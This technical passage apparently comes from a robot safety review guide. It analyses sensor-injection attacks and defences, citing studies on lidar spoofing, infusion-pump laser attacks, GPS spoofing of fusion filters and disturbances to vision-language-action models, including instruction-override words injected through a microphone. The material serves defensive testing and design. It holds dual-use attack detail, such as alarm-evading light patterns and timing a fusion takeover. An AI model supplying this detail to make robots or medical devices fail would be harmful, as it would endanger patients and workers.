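Error detection on the link can't catch a false signal that enters before it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, directed interference at the analog circuits of CMOS image sensors. This altered the raw image without triggering the usual digital integrity checks, because the data was already wrong before the link transmitted it unchanged.

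### Blur from a stabilizer that responds to sound

A camera's image stabilizer relies on a motion sensor, which can report false movement when sound makes it resonate. The stabilizer corrects for the false movement and blurs the image, even if the camera is still. Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) described this effect in *Poltergeist* and used it to attack the object detectors of self-driving cars.

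The blur depends on the false rotation rate and the exposure time. Suppose the robot's camera covers 60° with 1,920 pixels, or 32 pixels per degree. If its motion sensor falsely reports 10° per second during a 20-millisecond exposure, the stabilizer turns the view by 0.2°, and each point in the scene becomes a line about six pixels long. This hardly changes the image of a nearby person, but it could make a distant sign unreadable. With a 2-millisecond exposure, the line would be shorter than one pixel.

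Engineers describe such blur with a point spread function, a small pattern that shows how the camera spreads out a single point of light. The blurred image B is approximately

B = I ∗ h

where I is the sharp image, h is the point spread function and ∗ means convolution, which replaces every point of I with a copy of h. For a straight movement, h is a short line with a length and a direction. Lu and colleagues also include radial blur, which spreads from the center, and rotational blur, which follows circles around it.

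Researchers can use the formula to add the blur in software, as Lu and colleagues did in their simulations and as was done in the 2026 camera-radar tests. These tests show how a vision system responds to a given blur, but not whether a loudspeaker outside a particular robot could cause it. To find out, the engineers have to play sound at the finished robot and record images with the stabilizer on and off. If the images blur only when it is on, the stabilizer is correcting for movement that didn't happen. The robot drives on a flat floor, so it may not need a stabilizer.

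### False echoes at a distance sensor

Timing the return of a lidar's pulse is called time-of-flight measurement. The pulse travels to the object and back, so the distance is

d = ct/2

where t is the time between emission and return and c is the speed of light, about 300,000,000 m/s. An echo from a person 6 m away returns after 40 nanoseconds (ns). If the sensor instead accepts a pulse that arrives 10 ns later, the error is

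300,000,000 × 0.00000001 / 2 = 1.5 m

The sensor reports 7.5 m. Suppose the robot starts to brake when the reading falls to 1 m. If the reading is always 1.5 m too high, the robot would hit the person before it began to brake.

Filtering doesn't remove a false laser pulse, because the pulse is an in-band signal. The sensor may have an optical filter that lets in only the color of its own laser. This filter blocks most sunlight and lamplight, but it also lets in an attacker's laser of the same color.

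The effect of a false pulse depends on which echo the sensor reports. A pulse that arrives before the real echo makes the sensor report an object that is too close, and the robot stops unnecessarily. Hiding a person is harder, because a later pulse doesn't affect a sensor that reports the first echo, as long as the receiver still detects the real one. But if the sensor reports the strongest echo, a bright later pulse can replace the real one and make the person seem farther away. The company should find out which echo the sensor reports and whether the robot's software can read all of them.

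Some protections make it harder for an attacker to time false pulses. For example, a lidar can emit its own pulses at random moments. For a range of 20 m, the robot's sensor has to accept echoes for only 133 ns after each pulse. If it emits 10,000 pulses a second, a false pulse sent at a random moment has about one chance in 750 of arriving during one of those periods. The few that arrive in time produce scattered distances instead of a steady object.

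Random timing doesn't stop a device that detects each pulse and sends one back. If the device is 5 m from the robot, its pulse can't arrive sooner than 33 ns after the robot sends its own, so it can't make a false object appear closer than 5 m. It can still make one appear farther away, which is the more dangerous error for the robot.

A lidar can also send its light in a coded pattern, such as a changing sequence of pulses, and accept only echoes with the same pattern. This rejects pulses from other lidars and from an attacker who doesn't know the code. The lidar could still accept false echoes from a device that immediately repeats the incoming light, because the repeated light carries the same code.

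A supplier who claims timing or coding protection should therefore show results from two tests, one with pulses sent at random and one with a device that answers or repeats the lidar's own pulses. Without both, a reviewer should treat the protection as unproven. Xiao and colleagues' ratings of range and cost leave out lidar spoofing, so they can't replace either test.

An accidental reflection can cause the same failure as a hostile pulse, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI. In the warehouse, the beam might strike a polished steel panel 4 m away, bounce to a shelf 3 m farther on and return by the same path. The sensor would report 7 m and miss the panel.

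Some robots measure distance with ultrasound instead of light. Because sound is much slower, a 1.5 m error corresponds to a delay of almost 9 milliseconds, nearly a million times longer than with a laser. An attacker therefore needs far less precise timing. Xiao and colleagues also mention attacks that jam ultrasonic sensors with strong ultrasound.

### An infusion pump that trusted its drop counter

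A false optical reading in a hospital infusion pump can directly affect a patient. Park, Son and colleagues (2016), in *This ain’t your dose*, tested two pumps with infrared drop counters of the kind described earlier. Both pumps carried European safety certification.

The software in the pump the researchers examined most closely counted a drop whenever the sensor's voltage fell far enough below its recent average. It did not check whether the total amount of light was plausible. When they saturated the receiver with an infrared laser, real drops no longer changed the voltage, so the pump acted as if too little medicine was flowing and sped up. When they interrupted the beam, the voltage fell, and the pump counted a drop that did not exist. Enough of these false drops made it slow down.

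Over ten minutes, the attack raised the amount of fluid delivered to as much as 3.33 times the intended amount, or cut it to as little as 0.65 times. A patient who should have received 5 ml could have received almost 17 ml. The laser affected a drop sensor from 12 m away, and a patient or nurse would not have seen the infrared beam. The receiver had a filter against visible light, but the beam passed through it.

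The laser saturated the drop sensors of both pumps, but only one pump delivered too much. The other kept its normal speed during saturation, although false drops slowed it down. The harm therefore depended on how each pump's control software used the reading, and testing the drop sensor alone would not have shown this difference.

The pumps had alarms, and simple versions of the attack set off the alarm on one of them. Park and colleagues then found a pattern of light that did not set it off. They also discuss published safety requirements under which a pump with a flow sensor must sound an alarm if the flow stays more than 10% too high for over 15 minutes. That rule does not protect the patient if the flow reading is false.

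Manufacturers add drop sensors partly as a cross-check, since a pump can also work out the flow from its motor speed. In the pump that delivered too much, the extra sensor became a way to change the dose. If the software had compared the two flow rates and sounded an alarm when they disagreed, it could have caught the large overdose. The light level was another warning sign, because drops only reduce the light reaching the receiver, so a level above the normal maximum means light is coming from somewhere else.

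### A false scene or a false recording

Some changes are in the scene itself, so even a perfect camera would record them. Examples include a printed patch on a warehouse sign and a picture of a person projected on the floor. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) studies similar patches against traffic-light detectors. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) disrupted a robot's tasks by directing light at the scene. In work by Chen, Rampazzi and others, a laser shines on a traffic light instead of the camera, and reflectors inside the traffic light scatter the beam.

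Blinding, rolling-shutter stripes, lost rows and stabilizer blur all make the image differ from the scene. If the image shows a purple band across the aisle, for example, a worker standing beside the robot wouldn't see it. Shielding the data link or changing the shutter can prevent some of these errors, but neither would help against a printed patch, which the camera records correctly. A vision model that handles patches well still can't detect a person when all the pixels are at their maximum value.

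To tell whether a picture was projected on a wall or onto the camera's lens, a reviewer can ask what a different kind of camera would record from the same place. The second camera would also show the picture only if it was on the wall.

This question also helps with a case that seems to fit both descriptions. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible Perturbations*, lit objects with flickering LEDs. People saw an ordinary lit object, while a rolling-shutter camera recorded stripes that made a model give the attacker's chosen answer in up to 84% of attempts. The light was part of the scene, but the recording was false because a global-shutter camera would have shown an evenly lit object without stripes.

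The distinction also affects what investigators can find after an accident. A patch stays on the sign until somebody removes it, but Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker can switch a sensor attack on and off, so the only evidence may be in the robot's own records. The robot should therefore keep the original frames and the link's error reports, as well as the list of objects its model detected.

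An attacker can also combine the two methods. *TPatch* (2024) describes a printed patch designed to take effect only when sound blurs the camera's image. An inspector could photograph the patch with another camera, run the photograph through the robot's vision model, and get the right answer. To find the danger, the inspector would have to test the patch with the blur that the robot's own stabilizer can produce.

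## Tracing a false reading through the AI model, sensor fusion and the control loop

Once analysts know which false readings are possible, they have to work out what each one would make the robot do by following it through the software until it reaches the wheels or stops having an effect. The same false rotation reading could send one robot into a shelf and leave another on course, depending on how their software handles it.

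Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the path from input to movement as a chain:

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

The system estimates the state of the world sₜ from the user's task u, the stored context mₜ and the sensor readings oₜ. It uses this estimate to produce internal reasoning hₜ, a plan pₜ and an action aₜ. The action changes the state of the robot (rₜ₊₁) and its surroundings (xₜ₊₁). The sensors then measure the changed surroundings, so the chain is a loop. A trace starts at the first quantity that the false signal changes directly, such as oₜ when a laser hits the camera, and lists each later quantity it affects.

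In a robot with a VLA model, sₜ, hₜ and pₜ may exist only inside the network, where the analyst can't read them. Suppose the warehouse robot's VLA model turns camera images and the text of an order into a speed and a direction. A separate fusion program estimates the robot's position and heading, and a controller drives the wheels. The analyst then has three components to examine.

### Why a learned model rarely rejects an input

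A programmer can write a rule that rejects a temperature below absolute zero. A neural network has no such rule unless its training produced one, and the usual training of a VLA model gives it little reason to. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, explain that most of these models learn by imitating expert demonstrations. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce

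L(θ) = −E[Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l)]

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to the expert's action aₜ, given the observations so far, o≤ₜ, and the instruction l. E is the average over all demonstrations. The loss L falls when the model gives the expert's action a higher probability. If every demonstration came from working sensors, no example shows an expert stopping because the picture is false.

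The design of the output adds to the problem. Some VLA models choose among a fixed set of actions by giving each one a score z and converting the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so some action always comes first. If "forward", "left" and "stop" score 6, 2 and 1, the model gives "forward" a probability of about 98%. It would do the same for an image full of purple stripes that happened to produce those scores, because the probability only compares the actions with each other and doesn't measure how closely the image resembles the training images.

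Other models output the speed and direction directly, often without a probability. A third type, based on flow matching, starts from random numbers and changes them step by step into an action. It too produces an action for any image.

Many VLA models also output several future actions from one observation, which makes movement smoother but prolongs the effect of a false image. If the robot's model plans ten actions at a time and the robot carries out ten a second, one false image determines its actions for a second, during which it travels 1.5 m at top speed.

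A learned model can still ignore some false inputs. Xiao and colleagues note that neural networks pick out the useful parts of an image and can tolerate limited damage to the rest. This makes it hard for an attacker to get a particular result with a crude disturbance. They add that attackers increasingly use optimization, in which a program tries many signals and keeps those that cause the desired error. Tests with fixed disturbances therefore don't show the worst case.

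### Four robot models under eight disturbances

*Phantom Menace*, by Lu and colleagues, measured how much damage VLA models tolerate. The published version appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference. It covers four models: OpenVLA, its later version OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and its variant π0-fast.

The group first ran the models in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. It has four suites of tasks: Spatial changes the positions of the same objects, Object changes the objects, Goal changes the instruction but keeps the scene the same, and Long contains tasks with many steps.

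The six camera disturbances work by the mechanisms described in the previous section, and each has a weak, medium and strong setting. The two microphone disturbances remove the spoken instruction or add words to it. The next table gives the share of Spatial suite tasks that OpenVLA and π0 completed at each setting.

| Camera disturbance | OpenVLA (%) | π0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 96.8 |
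| Laser blinding | 85.0 / 68.2 / 0.0 | 96.4 / 97.2 / 57.0 |
| Projected picture | 83.0 / 59.4 / 59.4 | 98.4 / 97.8 / 97.8 |
| Stripes from lost rows | 63.6 / 34.8 / 45.0 | 99.2 / 97.0 / 97.8 |
| Wrongly joined frames | 24.0 / 4.6 / 0.4 | 96.2 / 96.0 / 95.2 |
| Colored laser stripe | 72.2 / 44.6 / 11.8 | 97.4 / 97.4 / 94.0 |
| Blur from the stabilizer | 3.4 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 96.6 / 82.0 |

Weak blur reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 84.7% to 3.4%, while π0 stayed at its normal level. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of images, since π0, π0-fast and OpenVLA-OFT combine several cameras. They also suggest that the two π0 models may have memorized which actions belong to which scene and instruction. Such a model can finish a familiar task while making little use of the camera images, but would be less reliable in a warehouse where people and crates move.

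The results from tests without an instruction give this suggestion some support. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6% of the Object tasks, but only 10.2% of the Goal tasks. The picture alone is enough to identify the task in the Object suite, where each scene goes with one instruction, but not in the Goal suite.

Small changes in the test could also change the results greatly. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.0% of tasks under medium laser blinding but 5.6% under strong blinding. Under strong blur, the same model completed 90.8% of the Spatial tasks but 9.4% of the Object tasks. A company that tested one kind of task at medium strength could miss both failures.

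The success rate also doesn't measure safety, because it counts a harmless stop and a collision as the same failure. In the simulations, the words added to the instruction were a command to ignore it and not move. OpenVLA-OFT completed almost no tasks with these words added, and a warehouse robot that failed in this way might stand still. On a real arm, Lu and colleagues saw more harmful failures. The gripper dropped objects or picked up the wrong one, and the arm hit things or moved erratically. A safety reviewer therefore also needs to know how often each kind of failure happened.

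### How well the simulation predicted the real arm

For the physical tests, Lu and colleagues used a robot arm with one camera above the table and another on the arm's wrist. They repeated each combination of model and disturbance ten times. They report strong agreement with the simulations, but their results support this much better for the microphone than for the cameras.

The simulation figures below are averages over the four suites, with the camera disturbances at full strength. The figures for the arm combine all six camera disturbances, which gives 60 trials per model.

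| Model | Camera: simulation | Camera: arm | No instruction: simulation | No instruction: arm | Added words: simulation | Added words: arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 16% | 0 of 60 | Under 1% | 0 of 10 | 47% | 3 of 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 72% | 1 of 60 | 62% | 7 of 10 | 2% | 0 of 10 |
| π0 | 75% | 11 of 60 | 18% | 0 of 10 | 78% | 9 of 10 |
| π0-fast | 75% | 0 of 60 | 38% | 3 of 10 | 86% | 9 of 10 |

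Without any disturbance, OpenVLA completed the arm's task in five of ten trials, OpenVLA-OFT in eight and both π0 models in all ten. The simulation correctly predicted which models each microphone disturbance would affect most. It also predicted that three of the four models would usually succeed despite the camera disturbances, but on the arm they almost always failed.

The gap is widest for the projected picture. Under the strong setting, π0 completed 97.8% of the simulated Spatial tasks but succeeded once in ten trials on the arm. With so few trials, its true success rate on the arm could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Even 45% is far below 97.8%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

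The two setups differed in their tasks and training data. The simulated tasks came from the LIBERO suites, and the group had tuned the models on LIBERO's own data. The arm only had to pick up a block and put it down, and its training data was one hour of a person controlling it remotely. A model with so little practice in a new setting may be less able to work around a damaged image.

The simulated disturbances were also simpler than real ones. To simulate the projection, the software pasted a semi-transparent picture onto the camera image. A real projector lights the objects and the table, and the camera may change its exposure in response.

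The simulated laser had a similar weakness. The software mixed the original image I with a recorded laser pattern P:

new image = (1 − α) · I + α · P

In the previous section's example, the worker's vest has a brightness of 180 and the wall behind it has a brightness of 90. Where the laser pattern is fully white (255), the medium setting (α = 0.5) changes these values to about 218 and 173, and the strong setting (α = 0.9) changes them to about 248 and 239. A neural network might still use the difference between the two values to find the worker. A real beam that saturates the pixels gives both areas the same maximum value, so that difference is lost.

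Lu and colleagues didn't change these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most. The microphone results probably agreed better because both setups turn the sound into text before it reaches the model, and text is easy to reproduce in software. A company can therefore use simulation to find disturbances that break its model, but shouldn't conclude from simulated images alone that a disturbance is harmless.

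### Training on disturbed images

Lu and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which includes deliberately disturbed inputs in the training data. They applied randomly chosen camera disturbances of varying strength to 30% of the data. The next table shows the effect on OpenVLA in the Object suite at medium strength.

| Camera disturbance | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | 61.0 | 84.0 |
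| Projected picture | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| Stripes from lost rows | 62.8 | 76.0 |
| Wrongly joined frames | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Colored laser stripe | 34.0 | 85.2 |
| Blur from the stabilizer | 0.0 | 66.6 |

Blur and laser stripes became much less harmful, but wrongly joined frames still stopped the model almost completely. In the Long suite, for example, OpenVLA's success rate with a projected picture fell from 14.0% to 11.8%, although Lu and colleagues write that performance improved for every disturbance.

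The training modestly reduced performance on clean images. Lu and colleagues put the average loss at about 3%, which fits the OpenVLA results, but the average across all four models and all four suites was only about 1.4 percentage points. An average can hide a larger loss on the task a company needs. For example, π0 lost 7.8 points on the Long tasks.

The group tested the trained models on the same six kinds of disturbance they had used in training. The results therefore show that a model can learn to handle disturbances it was trained on, but not that it can handle new ones. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe the gain as robustness to "out-of-distribution" disturbances (those unlike the training data). A stronger test would, for example, train a model without blur and then measure its performance under blur. The published results for the trained models also don't cover the real arm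 or the microphone.

This training rewards a model for finishing the task despite a bad image, which is useful when the image still contains enough information. If saturation has erased a worker from the image, the robot should slow down or stop. To teach this, the company would have to include examples in which stopping is correct.

### Driving models that explain their plans

Some newer driving models output a short explanation of their reasoning along with the path they plan. In 2026, experimenters tested one of them, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 driving scenes. They ran each scene with the original images and with eight degraded versions: four levels of random noise, two extremes of lighting and two levels of fog. This came to about 18,000 runs.

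The planned path deviated by 21.8 m when the degraded image changed the explanation, and by 4.1 m when it didn't. The deviation grew roughly in proportion to the noise, and cleaning up the images beforehand helped only slightly. The experimenters suggest monitoring the explanations for signs that the plan has become unreliable.

The evidence is weaker for a single image than for the averages. Across the kinds of disturbance, changes in the explanation and path deviation had a correlation of 0.99. Across individual runs, the correlation was 0.53, so changes in the explanation accounted for only about 28% of the variation in the path (0.53² ≈ 0.28). Deviations of 4.1 m also matter because they are wider than a traffic lane.

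A vehicle on the road receives only the degraded image, so it can't compare the explanation with one from a clean image. Its software could instead compare explanations from successive frames or different cameras, but the experiment didn't test this. Noise and fog make an image less clear without adding anything false. But if an attack produced a convincing picture of an empty road, the model might explain its plan consistently in every frame.

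### How fusion weighs a false reading

Sensor fusion can reduce the effect of a false reading by combining it with true ones. The reduction depends on how much weight the false reading gets.

Suppose a self-driving car has two estimates of its position, z_G from GPS and z_L from matching its lidar readings to a map. Each comes with an uncertainty, σ_G or σ_L, which is the typical size of its error. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average is

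estimate = w · z_G + (1 − w) · z_L, where w = σ_L² / (σ_G² + σ_L²)

Sensor fusion gives GPS more weight as the lidar position becomes less certain. If somebody sends false GPS signals that make the car appear 5 m to the left of its true position, the GPS receiver still reports its normal uncertainty of 1 m.

| Lidar uncertainty | Weight of GPS | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | About 1% | 5 cm |
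| 2 m | 80% | 4 m |

The false signal is the same in both rows. In the second row, heavy rain or an outdated map might have made the lidar position less certain without any action by the attacker.

The most common fusion method, the Kalman filter, repeats this average many times a second. Between measurements, it uses the IMU to predict how the vehicle has moved. It then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between the prediction and the new measurement. For a single quantity the fraction is

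K = P / (P + R)

where P is the square of the filter's uncertainty about its own prediction, and R is the square of the measurement's uncertainty.

Many filters also reject a measurement z that is too far from the prediction x. A common test rejects it if

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.841

This limit would reject about 5% of genuine measurements. With the lidar position as the prediction, it would also reject the 5 m error in both rows of the table, but an attacker can choose a smaller error. Greater lidar uncertainty lets larger GPS errors pass and gives them more weight in the estimate. When the uncertainty is 0.1 m, the largest GPS error that passes is about 1.97 m, and it moves the estimate by only 2 cm. When the uncertainty is 2 m, an error of almost 4.4 m passes and moves the estimate by 3.5 m.

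### When one sensor takes over

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, studied this problem in the fusion software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system then in use in robot taxis in China. The software combined GPS, lidar and an IMU, and its normal error was about 5 cm. They replayed a four-minute recording from a real drive and searched for the false GPS positions that would cause the largest sideways error within ten seconds.

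Sensor fusion usually limited the effect of false positions. In 71% of the cases, even the most damaging ones moved the estimate by less than 50 cm, short of the error of about 90 cm that would take the car off a local road. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 cm. But in 14% of the cases on the real recording, the error exceeded 2 m and was growing at an increasing rate.

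The software received five lidar positions for each GPS position. In a simplified calculation, if each lidar position removes half of the remaining error, only about 3% is left after five, and the next false GPS position starts almost from zero. If the lidar is uncertain and each position removes only 5%, about 77% remains, and the next false GPS position adds to it. Eventually the estimate is so far from the true position that the filter rejects the correct lidar readings as outliers, leaving only the false GPS positions to update the estimate.

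Shen and colleagues compared the cases with and without this takeover. The takeover was most closely associated with the filter's initial uncertainty and the uncertainty of the lidar position. Both came from ordinary sensor noise and inaccuracy, which is why the noise-free simulation didn't show the effect.

An attacker outside the car can't see these uncertainties, but can watch how the car moves and wait for a favorable moment. Given two minutes and the best settings for each of six recordings, this approach produced an error large enough to send the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3%. When the researchers chose the settings in advance, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. Random false positions rarely worked against Apollo (3.7% and 0.2%).

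These rates come from replayed recordings, not a moving car. When the researchers included the effect of the car's steering, the rates changed by less than 4%. In five of the six recordings, they had to replace the lidar position with the true one, which should have made the attack harder.

The quality of the filter made a large difference. In two other fusion programs, with normal errors of 1 to 2 m, even random false positions produced the off-road error in more than 95% of attempts. A reviewer therefore learns little from reading that a robot "uses sensor fusion" without also knowing how accurate the fusion is.

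In *Sensor CON-Fusion*, Nashimoto and others found a related weakness in filters that estimate a device's tilt by combining a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. According to Xiao and colleagues, a false signal to one sensor was enough to change the result if that sensor dominated the estimate, but had much less effect if the sensor had little weight.

*A State Estimation and Malicious Attack Game in Multi-Sensor Dynamic Systems* (2015) also shows mathematically that if an attacker can add only a limited total amount of random noise to several sensors, and the filter doesn't account for it, the noise does the most harm when all of it goes to the most accurate sensor. This is because, in the weighted average, noise with variance v (the square of its typical size) at a sensor with weight w adds w²v to the variance of the estimate, and the most accurate sensor has the largest weight.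 The sensor that engineers rely on most therefore often needs the most protection.

For the warehouse robot, the engineers can record how much weight the fusion program gives each sensor during normal work and find when one sensor dominates. For example, the program might calculate the robot's heading from the gyroscope and from fixed landmarks in the camera image. When the robot drives toward the loading door in low sun, the camera may lose the landmarks, leaving the program with only the gyroscope. An attacker targeting the gyroscope could wait for that moment or cause it by shining a light at the camera. Fusion protects the robot best if the robot also acts more cautiously when a sensor loses its signal.

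### What feedback corrects and what it adds up

The controller compares each measured value with the intended one and changes the motor power to reduce the difference. This closed-loop control, or feedback, compensates for a worn wheel or a heavy crate, and it also weakens some false readings.

A fast oscillation has little effect because the robot is too heavy to follow it. A simple model of a machine that responds with a delay τ reduces an oscillation of frequency f by the factor

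1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

If τ is 0.2 seconds, a false signal that oscillates five times a second (5 Hz) produces only 16% of the movement that a constant signal of the same size would. One that oscillates once every ten seconds produces 99%. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that flight controllers resist most false oscillations faster than 5 Hz. This protection has limits, and the drone in the sound tests crashed in all 20 of them.

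Feedback can't remove a constant error in the sensor it depends on. Suppose the robot should drive at 1 m/s and its wheel encoders read 0.3 m/s too low. When the robot is moving at the correct speed, the encoders read 0.7 m/s, so the controller adds power until they read 1 m/s. The true speed is then 1.3 m/s. The robot now needs 42 cm to stop instead of 25 cm when braking at 2 m/s².

A constant gyroscope error is worse because it builds up in the heading: 0.5° per second becomes 30° in a minute. If the robot is supposed to drive straight, the controller turns it at 0.5° per second in the opposite direction, so that the measured rotation is zero. The robot then drives along a slight curve, and its sideways error after t seconds is about

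y ≈ ½vωt²

where v is its speed and ω is the false rotation in radians per second. At 1.5 m/s, the robot is about 16 cm off course after 5 seconds and 65 cm after 10 seconds. (Xiao and colleagues describe such growth as exponential. For a constant error, the heading error grows in proportion to time and the sideways error with its square, which is slower but still enough to reach a shelf.)

*Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, a 2026 drone study by Han and Kim, shows how long such an error can last even when a fusion filter checks for it. In a simulator, they added a constant error of 0.06 radians per second (about 3.4° per second) to the gyroscope readings of a hovering drone. The controller turned the drone the other way until the measured rotation returned to zero. The reading looked stable while the drone kept turning, and after nine seconds the drone was tilted by 38°.

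The tilt was 3.3° after one second, fell to 0.5° after three seconds, and rose to almost 10° after five. An engineer who ended the test at three seconds could have concluded that the drone had recovered.

Han and Kim compared this with a false accelerometer reading, which they chose so that both errors would have the same physical effect during the first second. They repeated each test 50 times.

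| Measurement | Gyroscope error | Accelerometer error |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the filter began to correct it | 2.5 s | 0.14 s |
| Largest distance from the starting point | 404.5 m | 2.2 m |
| Time until that distance | 49 s | 3 s |

The filter could check the accelerometer quickly because GPS also gives a velocity, and a false acceleration soon makes the accelerometer and GPS disagree. No other sensor measured rotation directly, so the filter could detect a false rotation reading only after it had tilted the drone, the tilt had changed the drone's speed, and the drone had moved away from its expected position.

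Part of the difference comes from the setup. The two errors were equal only for the first second. After that, the false rotation kept increasing the tilt, and with it the sideways acceleration, while the accelerometer error stayed the same. The experimenters inserted the errors in software, so these tests show how the drone would react to a false reading, not whether sound could produce one. The simulated GPS updated 20 times a second, faster than the 5 to 10 times typical of real drones, so a real filter might respond more slowly.

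Nashimoto and others found that when noise was low, their filter gave most weight to the accelerometer and magnetometer, so a false gyroscope signal alone had little effect on the estimated tilt. But they examined the filter by itself. In the two drone control programs that Han and Kim examined, one controller receives the gyroscope reading almost immediately, before the filter has corrected it. The reviewer of the warehouse robot should therefore ask whether any controller takes readings directly from a sensor, since fusion can't correct those readings before the controller uses them.

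### Tracing four false readings on the warehouse robot

The analyst can now write one line for each dangerous reading and follow it from left to right. The entries below are for a robot whose distance sensor can brake it without the VLA model, and whose camera landmarks help correct its heading.

| False reading | What could weaken it | What the robot does | Time until possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
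| The words "open the gate" | Nothing after the speech model | Sends the command to the gate | About as long as the gate takes to open |
| An image with a person missing | A true reading from the distance sensor, or the next true image | Drives toward the person | 1 second, if ten actions follow from one image |
| A rotation of 0.5° per second | Camera landmarks, while they are visible | Curves off course | 10 seconds for an error of 65 cm |
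| A wheel speed that is 0.3 m/s too low | A speed calculated from the camera or distance sensor, if the software has one | Drives 0.3 m/s too fast | As soon as the robot has to brake |

These times help determine where protection has to act. A correction that takes five seconds could keep the robot close to its path in the third case but would come too late for the missing person.

The gate command differs from the others because the robot sends it only once. The robot measures its heading and speed repeatedly, so a later true reading can correct an earlier false one. But no later reading closes the gate again, and a visitor may already be inside. For an action like this, the analyst has to assume that one false reading is enough to cause harm.

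To check the table, the engineers can insert false values into the software of a robot driving in an empty area and record how the robot responds. They should start with the values found in the sensor tests and run each trial for at least a minute, because heading errors can take that long to show. They should also repeat the trials in poor conditions, such as glare or an aisle with few landmarks, where fusion has less information to correct the error.

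## Keeping unintended signals out of the sensor

Software can correct some false readings, but this takes time, and a single false gate command leaves no time for correction. Hardware can weaken an unintended signal before the ADC converts it to a number. A signal from outside reaches the robot's casing first, then any cover over the sensor, the transducer, the amplifier and filters, and finally the ADC. Engineers can add protection at each of these points, but interference from the power supply bypasses the first few.

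### Placement and housing

Moving a sensor is easy while the robot is still being designed. The IMU should sit far from the robot's own loudspeaker, and each ADC should sit close to its sensor. Shortening a microphone's wire from 10 cm to 1 cm, for example, raises the frequency at which the wire responds most strongly from about 750 to 7,500 MHz and reduces what it picks up at lower frequencies. Placement does little to block signals from outsiders, because they can choose where to stand.

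A casing may protect a sensor well or not at all. Trippel and colleagues tested two phones. One phone's casing reduced the accelerometer's largest false reading to about a fifth of the bare chip's, and the other's did not reduce it at all.

Damping material gives more reliable protection against sound. Tu and colleagues list foam, cloth made of fine metal fibers, and tiny isolating structures inside the sensor's package. Foam takes up space, and *Banshee* (2026), a study of sound attacks on stabilized cameras, adds that acoustic isolation increases weight, cost and complexity, and that strong sound may still get through.

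Suppose foam reduces the sound at the robot's IMU by 20 decibels, to a tenth of its amplitude. An attacker would need 100 times the power or, in open air, would have to get ten times closer. The longest published range for sound attacks on motion sensors, 7.7 m, would shrink to about 77 cm. The foam would help in the middle of the warehouse but not at the packing bench, where a loudspeaker could stand beside the robot.

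Sound can also reach the IMU as vibration through its mounting. A soft mount reduces this, but if it is too soft, the IMU moves separately from the robot and measures the wrong motion.

### Covers for microphones

A cover that protects a microphone from ultrasound must still let speech in. *MetaGuardian* proposes one made of acoustic metamaterial, which fits over the outside of the microphone and needs no power. Its internal shape weakens incoming ultrasound that the microphone would otherwise turn into false speech. The false speech is proportional to the square of the ultrasound's amplitude, so reducing that amplitude to a tenth reduces the false speech to a hundredth. It is still difficult to block a wide range of ultrasonic frequencies, keep the device working normally and fit the cover to different products.

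The same cover can block lasers if it is opaque. If it lets some light through, a stronger laser can make up for the loss, because the false signal is almost proportional to the light that reaches the microphone. The most sensitive speaker in the 2020 laser tests responded to 0.5 milliwatts. Behind a cover that let through 1% of the light, it would have responded to 50 milliwatts, still less than the 60 used in some of those tests.

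A bend in the sound path or a plate in front of the microphone's diaphragm can block a laser beam, which travels straight, while still letting sound pass around it. However, Cyr and colleagues describe earlier tests in which reflected laser light reached phone microphones through L-shaped sound paths. The walls of the path therefore need to absorb light, including infrared. Silicon is a poor material for the plate because it lets much of the infrared through. Any such barrier also reduces the microphone's sensitivity to sound somewhat.

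An opaque coating over the chip protects only against the current that light produces in the chip. Under infrared light, the coatings that Cyr and colleagues tested often failed to do even that. The coating needs to cover the chip completely and block both infrared and visible light.

Cyr and colleagues suggest building a small light or temperature sensor into the microphone, but they did not test one. The robot could use the sensor's readings to decide when to ignore a recording, although the light would still reach the microphone. A silicon light sensor would miss infrared above about 1,100 nanometers, but a temperature sensor might detect the heat from such a beam. Either kind would need testing in direct sunlight to make sure that the robot doesn't ignore its microphone whenever it passes a window.

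### Shields against radio waves and magnets

A metal shield around the analog wires and circuits reduces radio interference. It adds weight and cost, and interference can still enter through any opening for a cable or connector.

Magnetic shielding is harder. Barua and Al Faruque point out that a thicker shield can stop a stronger field, but a strong enough field can get through a shield of any thickness, so they conclude that shielding cannot be a sensor's only defense. The robot's wheel encoders also need an opening in the shield to let in the field they measure, and the field from an attacker's magnet can enter through the same opening.

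### Choosing a transducer

Some transducers respond much less than others to unintended signals. In Trippel and colleagues' tests, five of the 20 accelerometer models came from one manufacturer and were intended for cars. Three of them showed no effect, and the other two gave false readings of at most 0.15 g, compared with up to 7.9 g among the remaining models. The tests did not cover frequencies above 30,000 Hz.

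The chip's orientation can also help. Five of the 17 affected accelerometer models responded to sound along only one axis. A robot on a flat floor has little need to measure vertical acceleration, so its engineers could mount such a chip with the vulnerable axis pointing up. This adds no expense, but the engineers have to measure each axis separately.

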